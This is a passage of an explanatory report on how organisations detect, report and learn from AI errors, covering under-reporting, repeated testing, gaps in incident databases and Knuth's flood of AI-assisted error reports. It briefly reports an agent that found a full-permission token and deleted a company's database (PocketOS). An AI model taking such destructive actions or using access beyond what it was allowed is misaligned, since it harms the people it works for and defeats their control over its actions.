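| A program that recalculates headline figures | The office's technical staff | Wrong figures from any source | It covers only the figures somebody thought to include |
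| The model | The developer | The same error for all its users | The developer never hears of it, or the change causes new errors |

The people who notice an error often lack the power to prevent the next one. In the transport example, a depot planner noticed that the buses were no fuller, but probably had no access to the assistant's instructions. The developer could change the model but has no reason to know about the briefing. A report therefore needs to reach someone who can act on it, and to include the request, the wrong answer and the evidence against it. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway could add a delay to its interface because it controlled the interface and knew which command had caused the loss.

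Someone also has to test whether the change worked. The false claims about Martin Bernklau disappeared, then returned three days later. A model's answers also vary from one run to the next, so one clean run is weak evidence of a fix. If an error appears in 30% of runs, a single run will be clean 70% of the time without any fix, but ten independent runs will all be clean less than 3% of the time. The office could save the request that produced the error and run it ten times, in different wordings, whenever the model or its instructions change.

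### Why people may not report a mistake

An organisation may not recognise a recurring mistake if people correct it without reporting it. Suppose 20 employees each meet the same error once, and each has a 10% chance of reporting it. There is a 12% chance that nobody reports it and a 39% chance that at most one person does. In the latter case, the organisation has either no record of the error or a single report that looks like an isolated accident.

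The evidence that people under-report AI mistakes is mostly indirect. Reviewers in Beck and colleagues' study let more errors through when objecting took extra work. A long form may likewise deter employees from reporting a mistake, especially if they have already fixed it and gain nothing by reporting it.

Internal forms also don't collect reports from people outside the organisation, such as the researcher who exposed Deloitte's false references or the lawyers who find invented cases in their opponents' filings. These people need a public address for reports and a named person who must reply.

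Fear of blame gives employees another reason to stay silent, since reporting an AI's mistake may mean admitting that they approved it. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) tested how people judge a human adviser who makes errors while working with an AI assistant. Errors reduced people's trust in the adviser, and the loss did not differ significantly whether the AI intervened proactively, reactively or not at all. The study concerns trust in advisers, not their willingness to report errors, but it gives them little reason to expect that an AI's corrections will protect their reputation.

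Holding people responsible for results may encourage them to check for errors, but it also gives them a reason to hide the ones they miss. An organisation could instead judge employees by whether they made the required checks and reported problems promptly. This seems sensible, but the experiments described here do not test it.

### What incident databases leave out

Public databases could let organisations learn from one another's failures, but each database covers only part of what happens. Wang and colleagues built their study of agent failures from two such databases. When they compared the incidents with "agent" in the title, they found 20 in one database and 16 in the other, but only six were in both.

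That small overlap suggests that both collections miss many cases. If each had picked up incidents independently, and every incident had the same chance of inclusion, the likely total would be

20 × 16 / 6 ≈ 53.

Together the databases contained 30 of these, so about 23 would be missing from both. This is a very rough estimate. Both databases rely on media reports, so they are likely to include the same famous cases and miss the same obscure ones, and the true total could be much higher. But if they gave the same incident different titles, the comparison may have missed some matches, which would make the estimate too high.

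Incident reports often lack the details that another organisation would need to learn from them. According to Wang and colleagues, they rarely document consistently whether an agent needed approval, whether it ran in the background or how much it was able to do, and they describe the interaction between the person and the agent unevenly. These details matter because the same model can fail differently depending on how a company sets it up. If a report states only that an agent deleted a database, other companies learn little except to be careful. They would learn more if it also stated that the agent found a token with full permissions and that the deletion took effect immediately.

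People can also learn the wrong lesson from an early report if nobody updates it. Someone who read only an early account of the PocketOS deletion would not learn that the company got its data back. A follow-up entry could record what the company recovered, how long that took and which change would have prevented the loss.

### When reports arrive faster than anyone can check them

Encouraging more reports helps only if someone has time to read them. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has welcomed reports of errors in his books for more than fifty years. In a notice titled *Moratorium*, Knuth (2026) writes that language models have made his readers so productive that reports now arrive much faster than he can read them. He will not look at any report submitted after 25 November 2026 until he has posted an updated list of that book's known errors. The notice currently lists no books as open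 to new reports.

In this case, AI helps readers find Knuth's own mistakes. He found from a random sample that the vast majority of recent reports repeated errors others had already submitted. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #7* (2026) notes that he has not described most of the reported errors as imaginary. It also reports a similar strain on bounty programmes, through which software companies pay outsiders for finding flaws. Rewards may add to the number of reports. Knuth has traditionally credited $2.56 at a fictional bank to the first person to find an error in certain books.

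Even accurate reports can overwhelm the person who has to verify them. Suppose 200 reports describe only 20 different errors. If it takes 30 minutes to verify a new error and five minutes to recognise a repeat, the new errors take 10 hours and the repeats take 15. With a public list of known errors, readers might withhold nine-tenths of the repeats, which would reduce the total from 25 hours to 11.5. Knuth plans to publish such lists, but he insists on verifying everything himself, so he has to work through the existing reports first.

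Repeated reports of an error are more useful to an organisation that collects reports about an AI. If 20 employees report the same wrong comparison year, the organisation learns that the problem is common, and it should probably change the instructions as well as the briefings. It can group the reports and investigate the error once, while counting how many people encountered it. But if all 20 employees asked the same AI to look for errors, their reports are weaker evidence, because that AI may have wrongly reported the same error 20 times.
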